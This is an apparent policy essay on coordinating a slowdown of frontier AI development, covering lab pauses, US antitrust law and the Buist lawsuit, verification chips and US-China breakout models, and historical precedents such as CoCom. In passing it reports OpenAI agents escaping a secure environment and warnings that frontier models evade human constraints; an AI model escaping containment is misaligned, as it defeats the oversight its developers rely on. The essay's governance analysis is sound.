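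If Anthropic's next model reaches customers six weeks late, a rival could still take some of its business, even if the most dangerous capabilities are delayed by only days. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to be expensive.

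In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. If reaching a critical level of capability took six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, six waits would add at most 84 days. The first essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the proposed law falls well short of that. Six 90-day waits would add about 18 months only if all capability research stopped during each wait, and it would not.

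Another doubt, raised by a reader of StanislavKrym's post, is that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei says the delay was a deliberate decision, and an employee could expose the claim if it were false. But a rival deciding whether to match the delay would want better evidence, which embedded evaluators might be able to supply.

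### Did any lab wait for another?

None of the labs' announced slowdowns depended on another lab slowing down. OpenAI paused in August because of its own framework and security problems, and it set no condition about rivals in its statement. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training a second time, after its agents escaped from a secure environment again. Anthropic paused in the summer after its own incidents, and it delayed pretraining to meet its own higher standard. Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal but did not announce a comparable pause at the time.

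The closest thing to a conditional commitment was Anthropic's statement in June about what it expected to do if others verifiably slowed. The condition was never met, so the statement remains untested.

The labs may still have influenced one another. Anthropic could have found a six-week delay easier to accept after watching OpenAI lose time to its security problems. Lehane's account also shows that the companies were talking. But if OpenAI had returned to full speed in December, Anthropic's delay would not have ended automatically, and Anthropic could not have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise.

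The 2026 attempt produced several levers that single actors control, instead of the coalition lever Amodei proposed. These can still work after another firm or state walks away, but all of them have been brief or partial. This fits Gan's model of three labs, in which a lab that slows down alone needs a much larger safety benefit to justify a given delay than it would under a common rule.

### What antitrust law forbids

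Antitrust law protects competition between firms, on the theory that customers get better products and lower prices when sellers compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers agreements, so a firm that decides by itself to make less of something does not violate it. Competitors can make an agreement without writing it down, through conversations or an exchange of assurances.

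Suppose a town has three bakeries. If one bakes fewer loaves, customers can go to the other two, but if all three agree to bake fewer, bread becomes scarce and they can charge more. Lawyers call such an agreement an output restriction, and courts treat it much like an agreement on prices.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Under the "rule of reason", they examine the market and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it. But some kinds of agreement are so likely to be harmful that courts treat them as illegal "per se", without hearing the justification. Price-fixing is the standard example, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output the same way.

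A joint slowdown could look like an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to delay the development and release of their products. Felstead considers this the main legal danger. The labs would ask a court to apply the rule of reason, and they could cite a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football. The Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist. This argument is harder for the labs to make, because each can sell an AI model without the others' cooperation.

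### The engineers who argued for safety

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition among engineers was dangerous.

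The labs would be making an uncomfortably similar argument, that competition makes them build AI too fast to be safe. Felstead thinks a court might see a difference, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from a lab. A client who hires a careless engineer could have chosen a better one, although the people who later cross the bridge had no such choice.

The safety argument is more likely to succeed if the agreement restricts less. Competitors often write technical standards together, such as rules for electrical wiring, and courts usually apply the rule of reason if the process is fair. Five labs that agreed on how to test a model for hacking abilities would be in a similar position. If they also agreed not to train a larger model before June, their position would be much closer to that of the bakeries.

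Governments have also acted against agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting liability. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. The carmakers were accused of holding back technology that protected the public, whereas the labs would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. A court might take that difference into account, but the cases show that an agreement about the pace of research can be illegal even if it never mentions prices.

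### Why the labs could not rely on a contract

Labs that don't trust each other could sign a contract requiring any lab that resumed training early to pay the others a large sum. This would make leaving less attractive, but a US court won't enforce an illegal agreement. If Lab A sued Lab B for resuming training, B could argue that the contract had violated the Sherman Act from the start, and A would have to admit its own part in the agreement.

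This can cause trouble even if the pact isn't clearly illegal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.5, staying was worth 12 to a lab and leaving was worth 13. A penalty of just over 1 would therefore keep the lab in if enforcement were certain. If the lab thinks there is only a 20% chance that a court would enforce the penalty, the penalty has to be more than 5.

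Legal risk can also make staying less attractive. Suppose taking part exposes a lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of 0.5 per period. Staying is then worth 11, which doubles the gap, so the uncertain penalty must exceed 10.

A lab that wanted to leave could also use the law as an excuse, saying that its lawyers had advised it to withdraw. The other labs would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. Antitrust authorities also sometimes encourage exits by not punishing the first company that reports a secret cartel. Daimler took part in the diesel agreement but paid no fine because it revealed the scheme. If the labs announced their slowdown publicly, there would be less to reveal, though they might still have private arrangements about checks and deadlines.

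Felstead also points out that formal commitments, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause more likely to last, but they are what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. Firms with only a vague understanding would be safer in court, but they could abandon it more easily.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They seek to represent subscribers across the country, and they argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want an order to stop the alleged agreement and treble damages, which are three times the loss a jury finds.

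The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. It doesn't accuse the companies of inventing the danger. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July employee statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

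To get to trial, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that these facts plausibly describe an agreement to slow down. Supporting an idea isn't the same as committing to carry it out, and the essay left the common limits to be worked out later. Two other facts also help the labs: OpenAI announced its pause before the essay appeared, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own reasons for slowing down. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is probably the plaintiffs' most useful fact, because it suggests there were private talks, and they could ask to see what was said.

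The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. That looks difficult, because the suit was filed six days after the alleged agreement and all the companies' products kept improving that year. Loss would be easier to show in a later suit over a real pause that lasted months. As an invented example, suppose 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month pause makes the service worth $1 a month less to each. The loss is $240 million, or $720 million after trebling, and a single defendant can be liable for all of it.

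That is a lot of money, but only a small fraction of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to spending on computing power in 2026. A lab that believed a pause would prevent a catastrophe could afford the risk. Its lawyers might worry more about years of litigation, claims from business customers and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against executives in flagrant cases.

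Antitrust class actions often take years, so in December 2026 the labs still can't use *Buist* to determine which kinds of coordination are legal. Even a quick dismissal might not resolve this, because a judge could find that there was no agreement without deciding whether a real one would be lawful.

### The request for an exemption

Congress can exempt an activity from antitrust law. Earlier in 2026, senators sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). No such exemption had become law by the time of the *Buist* complaint, which states this explicitly.

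The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

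The suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests are more compatible than Ferguson suggests. A company that wanted everyone to slow down could ask the government to require a slowdown or to let companies arrange one themselves, and might well ask for both if it expected one to fail. The scope of the exemption is more worth debating. Labs would have little opportunity to raise prices if they were allowed only to discuss dangerous test results, and considerably more if they were allowed to agree on how fast to develop new models.

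The US government is a holdout here, in the sense used for the chipmaking controls. The labs can't safely make a binding pact without its consent, and it has shown little interest in any terms.

### Lawful routes to a slowdown

#### Separate decisions

Each lab can decide on its own to slow down, announce the decision and watch what the others do. Antitrust law permits competitors to behave alike as long as they don't agree to. If Anthropic published its 14-day rule and OpenAI independently adopted the same one, a plaintiff would need evidence beyond the matching rules to prove an agreement.

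Conditional announcements are riskier. The FTC can act against a company that invites a competitor to collude, even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had signaled on a public investor call that it would raise prices if a rival cooperated. A lab that publicly offered to stop for as long as its rivals stopped might face a similar accusation, although it could point to a safety purpose that Valassis lacked. A lab therefore takes less legal risk by slowing down unconditionally, which hurts its own business, than by making a conditional offer that might persuade its rivals to slow down too.

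#### Agency review letters

A group of companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department's answer is called a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advice. In 2000 the department told an electricity research group that it did not intend to challenge a plan to share information about cyberattacks. Labs could probably get a similar letter for sharing reports of AI incidents.

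A letter about a slowdown would be harder to get and would protect the labs less than they might like. It states only the department's current intentions, so a later administration could change course, and it doesn't stop subscribers or states from suing. Felstead suggests the two agencies could instead publish general guidance on when the rule of reason would apply to a safety pause. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have raised AI safety.

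#### Research joint ventures

Under a law that Congress first passed in 1984, courts must apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures. If the members of a venture notify the government of it, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Several labs could use this law to study alignment together or run a shared testing centre.

The law would not cover the slowdown itself, because it excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's own secrets. Five labs could jointly develop a test for dangerous hacking abilities, but the law wouldn't protect a promise by all five to stop training if one model failed it.

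Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that centers on that promise. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all sign a pact. The risk falls in between if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a pact.

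#### Government-sponsored voluntary agreements

The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies that serve national defence. Companies that keep to an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The government supervises their meetings, and the attorney general has to find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic.

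A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national security could try to use the same power for a slowdown. This would be unusual, because the government has mostly used such agreements to increase supply. It would also require the president's approval, which Trump is unlikely to give. Because the agreement would be voluntary, a lab could still leave at any time.

#### Legislation

Congress could exempt coordination among the labs from antitrust law, or it could order the labs to slow down. An exemption would let them write enforceable contracts, but each lab would still have to choose to sign. An order would bind every lab within US jurisdiction. Felstead calls an order the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, but also the least likely in the near term.

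Amodei's proposed waiting period is an order of this kind. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a lab from liability for harm. Those terms make the proposal look less like a deal in which the labs accept light rules in return for immunity.

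The labs can lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court decided in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly asking for legislation, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to joint lobbying.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | Could it cover a promise to slow down? | What happens if one lab leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each lab's own | No promise to cover | The others' slowdowns continue unless they choose to stop |
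| Agency review letter | Justice Department or FTC | Possibly, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue | The others have no reliable contract to enforce |
| Research joint venture | The labs that join | No, only the shared research | The shared research can continue |
| Government-sponsored agreement | The president and the attorney general | Possibly | The others keep their legal protection but may follow |
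| Exemption | Congress, and usually the president | Yes | The others can sue if the contract sets a penalty |
| Compulsory slowdown | Congress, and usually the president | Not needed | A lab can't leave without breaking the law or moving abroad |

A compulsory slowdown would let the US government restrain American labs on its own, instead of relying on the labs to agree among themselves. A later Congress could repeal it, and it would not cover Chinese labs.

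### The plaintiffs' case for competition

The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down for safety, but they object to labs agreeing to do it, which they call a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". When one lab slows down alone, customers who don't think the extra safety is worth the wait can switch to a competitor. They lose that option if all the labs slow down together, so a lab that wastes the time doesn't lose customers for it.

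A court might also struggle to distinguish a sincere pact from a cartel. Labs spend heavily on research because their rivals do. By agreeing to slow down, they could all save money and keep their market positions, even if the danger were imaginary. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

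The argument's weak point is that a lab's customers don't bear most of the danger. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can switch to a safer one, but switching does little to protect them from an accident at the company they left. Competition can make firms careful about harming their own customers without making them careful about harming other people, as it has with pollution. Governments usually address such harm through regulation, which the plaintiffs also say they would accept.

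The concern about cartels is harder to answer, and it should affect the design of any pact. An outside body could decide when a pause begins and ends, and the labs could agree not to discuss prices. They could also commit the computing power they save to safety research, so that slowing down would not increase their profits. A court might still reject the pact, but labs that refused these conditions would deserve the plaintiffs' suspicion.

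### Sacks's dare

Sacks's simpler challenge is that no law prevents a lab from slowing down tomorrow. He argues that if its leaders believe the present pace could end in catastrophe, they should slow down whatever anyone else does. If they keep going while asking for regulation, the public may reasonably conclude that they are less worried than they say, or that they want rules that would burden smaller competitors.

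Events in 2026 give this some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without an exemption, and neither collapsed. Anthropic recommends a 60-day wait for everyone but has chosen 14 days for itself. The request for a waiver can't explain that choice, because a company can delay its own models without anyone's permission.

Competition can explain it, because a lab that waited much longer than its rivals could lose its place at the frontier. This was also part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause. A lab can sincerely want all labs to slow down and still not want to slow down alone.

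But that defence covers only slowdowns long enough to make a lab lose its position. The labs have tried waits of a few weeks and survived them, so they could probably try somewhat longer ones without losing their position. The administration could test the labs' sincerity more directly by offering a narrow waiver with strict conditions and seeing which labs signed. Instead, it dares them to act while refusing to consider a waiver, which leaves them only the slowdowns that each can make alone.

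## Judging an agreement between the United States and China

No American law can slow Chinese labs, so slowing the whole frontier would take both countries, the smallest possible coalition of states. If each independently had a 0.9 chance of keeping to a deal for a year, the deal would last the year with probability 0.81. A pact that needed all five of its member labs, each with the same chance, would last with probability 0.59.

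### How long the United States could slow down alone

Amodei wants the industry to slow down without losing the US lead in AI, which limits how much it can slow down without China. If Chinese labs keep going, China will overtake the democracies once the delay exceeds their lead.

Recent estimates of the American lead range from three to seven months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Anyone can download these models, and the best of them are Chinese. Both estimates cover only released models. The leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese labs may too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

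If the lead is *L* months and American labs slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed, Chinese labs catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| American lead | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay never exceeds the lead. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is four to eight times a three-month lead. Even his proposed compulsory wait might be too much, since Lifland estimated that it would delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than that lead.

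These calculations assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If half of Chinese labs' progress came from copying American models, a full stop in the United States would eventually halve their speed too, and a three-month lead would last about six months. The lead can also change. Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 attributes much of it to computing power and warns against making it easier for China to catch up. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the lead to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, but it would also give the United States less reason to sign a deal that preserved the balance between the two countries.

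### Breakout

If China slows down as well, the lead no longer limits how long the slowdown can last, but each side has to worry that the other will cheat in secret. Breakout time is how long a side that starts cheating needs to gain a decisive advantage. A deal is safe only if the other side can detect the cheating and respond within the breakout time. This limit applies in addition to the detection-lag formula described earlier.

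Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month lead is decisive and the United States starts three months ahead. If one side cheats by advancing at normal speed while the other stands still, the United States needs three months to gain a decisive lead and China needs nine. Suppose also that inspectors visit every three months, the other government takes a month to decide what to do, and its labs need another month to get back to full speed. The response could then take five months, which is fast enough to stop China but too slow to stop the United States. If chips reported violations within a week, the response could take about 2.25 months, which is fast enough to stop either country.

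China therefore has more reason than the United States to insist on fast inspection, even though Americans tend to worry more about Chinese cheating. A cheating country would probably advance more slowly than this example assumes, because it could use only the chips it had hidden. Keeping labs ready to restart would speed up the response, but it would also help a country planning to cheat.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in verification, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that if chips reported in nearly real time, a party that cheated would have to win extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. In April 2025, they did not find such a quick win very plausible. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, so breakout times may well have become shorter, though a breakout within hours still seems extreme.

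### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie also model the choice to cheat. They assign a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to losing the race or to a catastrophe. *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that whoever cheats first would win if there were no catastrophe. Cheating is then worth *W*(1 − *d*)*q*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

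| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning (*q*) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If detection is fast, *q* might be close to 50% for two equal rivals, and all three rows would then describe a stable agreement. But the second row leaves little room for error, and a government that expected victory to bring it most of the world's wealth might value winning at far more than 2.

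The model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the first row would fall from 74% to 68%, because a failed gamble would be less bad.

A country that is far ahead may not want to join an agreement. With the values in the first row, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. The other country would expect only 0.27 from racing, so it could offer concessions, such as better terms of trade, and still be better off with an agreement.

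### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie propose chips with an extra processor, sealed against tampering, that could prove to outsiders what each chip had done. An agreement could use these chips in two ways.

In a verification agreement, both countries promise to follow certain rules, such as running safety tests during training, and the chips show whether they do. The chips don't enforce the rules, so the only thing stopping a country from breaking them is the expectation that the other will find out and retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too.

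In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed checks, and changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from both governments. A country that left the agreement could not immediately start a forbidden training run on its existing chips. It could make new chips without these restrictions, but that would take time, and the other country could react.

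Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report would probably make an agreement more stable than chips that enforce its rules. Suppose the chips enforce the rules, and one country secretly finds a way to unlock its own. When the other country finds out, its chips are still locked, and unlocking them may take months. The cheating country could make the delay worse by refusing to sign any change to the rules. If the chips only report, the other country can respond immediately, so the first to cheat gains less.

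The drawback is that if such an agreement collapsed, both countries would own huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for everything it had prohibited. The race could then be faster and more dangerous than if they had never signed. In the model, that danger deters cheating, because a higher chance of catastrophe lowers the value of leaving. But both countries would still face the danger if one left anyway, by mistake or after a change of government. Enforcement would also be the better choice if a very short violation could be decisive, since no response would come in time.

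Renewing a ruleset is a particular problem when an agreement has only two members. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, to force everyone to install the latest one. If the two governments couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of governments extend the old version, but a majority of two is both, so either government could still threaten to lock the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for itself.

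Both designs also depend on each country trusting chips that the other may have tampered with. One solution is to fit two security processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of new chips in great detail. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and would almost certainly pick one from a batch of 10,000. A frontier lab uses the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s, so sampling would be a good defence against large-scale tampering in the factory. It would be less effective against a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once.

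Countries that disagreed about a suspected breach would need a way to restore trust. A government might say that 5,000 chips had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. If chips needed a renewable licence to operate, both governments could refuse to renew the licences for the missing chips, and an honest government would have no reason to object. A country caught cheating could also accept more intrusive inspections for a while, though the other would wonder what else it had hidden.

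### Published proposals and a missing great power

Belfield's proposal starts with the United States and its allies. An International AI Agency would check that members regulate their frontier labs properly, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export advanced chips to any state without a certified system. Agreements with adversaries come last, so China could stay out without stopping the plan, but the threat of losing chip imports would weaken as Huawei's output grew. The plan could not go ahead without the United States, because its companies design most of the chips that make membership attractive.

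*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to data centre, and legal controls on production and sales. The paper compares these to the legs of a tripod, because the system fails if any one is missing. A pause would likewise need both the United States and China, since a pause in only one would last no longer than that country's lead, or might let the other win the race.

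Smaller powers could also start negotiations. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* responds to Amodei by proposing a United Nations General Assembly process on verification. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so neither great power could stop the process from starting. But the Assembly's resolutions generally don't bind states, and inspectors would still need permission to enter an American or Chinese data centre.

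The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more direct leverage, because both great powers depend on their chipmaking machines or memory. They could in theory sell only to countries that accepted inspection, but the United States could threaten them with the foreign direct product rule, and their own companies would lose their largest customers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) also finds that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they are anxious about access to frontier technology.

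Other plans assume that governments will act only in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing treaty texts now that governments could adopt quickly after an AI crisis. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a scenario with two to four weeks of frantic work on an initial deal between the United States and China. The interim agreement, possibly with strict requirements on large data centres, would then allow about three months to negotiate a better one.

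| Proposal | If the United States stays out or leaves | If China stays out or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Loses most of its leverage over chips | Continues, but restrains China only while it needs imported chips |
| Compute Pause Button | No global pause | No global pause, unless chip controls keep Chinese training below the limit |
| United Nations verification process | Can set standards but not inspect American labs | Can set standards but not inspect Chinese labs |
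| Interim deal between the two | Ends | Ends |

### *A Narrow Path*, tested against Chinese politics

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. Independent national regulators would license large models and could shut down projects or dissolve companies, and a treaty would commit countries to the same rules. A deliberate search for weaknesses (a red-teaming exercise) found four in how the plan would work in China.

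Chinese regulators are not independent of the government or the Communist Party, so they might overlook violations by a favoured lab. Local officials might protect a lab that brought their region growth and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A lab might also train several models just below the legal threshold and combine them. China's government would have less reason to comply once the country could make enough advanced chips at home.

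The first three weaknesses suggest that treating China as one actor is too simple, as it was with the US government. One proposal from the exercise was to rely on technical competence and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with international inspectors alongside state bodies. The fourth weakness is harder to fix and also applies to the United States. Sharing the economic benefits of safe AI might help, because a country that left the agreement would lose its share.

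### The hotline and Chinese statements

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Within a week the governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

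The warning channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped from a lab in one country and attacked computers in the other. A prompt warning might keep the second country from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel doesn't require either country to slow AI development, and neither would gain much by leaving it. It would be easier for a government to stay in and not report embarrassing incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

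The dialogue might go further. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, according to the same report, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri called the channel a good first step but pointed out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next talks should cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

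Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. A domestic law would give China something to offer in negotiations, but neither statement says that China would slow its labs or let foreigners inspect them.

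### Would either side accept inspection?

An agreement may be feasible because both governments have an interest in one. Neither wants to lose control of its own AI, and on Aarne and Petrie's figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in a deal. Frontier training also needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the rivalry.

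Wilkinson and colleagues think enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for now. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes.

The argument about the United States is the weaker of the two. A slowdown imposed by American law alone would use up the American lead over China, while a treaty could slow China as well. A US government that wanted a slowdown of more than a few months would therefore need a treaty. The present administration doesn't want one, but that could change after an election or a serious accident.

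The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Chips that report on their own use could, in principle, prove that a model had passed a test without revealing its weights. But Aarne and Petrie also expect foreign observers in chip factories, a registry of data centres, and intelligence agencies searching for hidden data centres. China has already questioned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions in its chips. American labs would object too, and Anthropic would presumably show a Chinese inspector much less than it let METR publish.

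The two governments could start with a less intrusive step, such as declaring their largest data centres and letting each other check the declarations against satellite images and electricity use. These checks would not show what the chips were doing, so they couldn't support a slowdown by themselves. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Neither country would have to give up any of its lead to do this. Waiting is riskier, because chips of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe would take years to develop and install, and an interim deal made in a crisis might last only three months.

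## What earlier coalitions show about exits

An agreement on AI between the United States and China would have few close precedents, but states, companies and scientists have tried joint restraint before. Seven of those attempts can be used to check the models of exit. Four ended, two held, and outsiders bypassed the seventh.

### A Cold War embargo that outlived its worst breach

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) tried to keep Western technology with military uses out of communist countries. It began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement with no legal force. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed every other member's consent.

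CoCom's members nearly always approved requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. The unanimity rule let the strictest member keep a listed item under embargo and let a reluctant member block new restrictions.

US aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet members stayed for almost four more decades. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they still found CoCom useful, though they complained about American delays.

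CoCom members dealt with violations in private, so outsiders can't date the first breach. The most famous breach began in April 1981. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union four machines for shaping submarine propellers for $17.4 million. It sold four smaller ones for $10.7 million in 1983, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied computer controls. Both firms told their governments that the equipment was less capable than it was. The sales became public only in 1987. Accounts differ on whether this happened after a trading company's employee informed CoCom or after the US Defense Department noticed quieter submarines.

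Japan then barred the subsidiary from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. If the firm had expected that penalty, a 28% chance of discovery would have made $28 million of sales not worth the risk. It presumably expected a lighter penalty or thought it would not be caught. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 the United States added penalties for foreign firms that broke CoCom's rules, though Congress weakened them, according to Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls*.

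CoCom lasted about seven years after the scandal and closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its members kept many of the controls in their national laws, and in 1996 they joined a looser arrangement that includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. The US government has therefore had to bargain with the Netherlands and Japan separately over chipmaking tools.

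### One notice that ended a naval treaty for five powers

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No single battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan accepted a lower ceiling partly because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

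The first breaches were small. Italy and Japan built cruisers that exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and the treaty stayed in force. Naval competition also shifted to cruisers, because the treaty capped their size but not their number.

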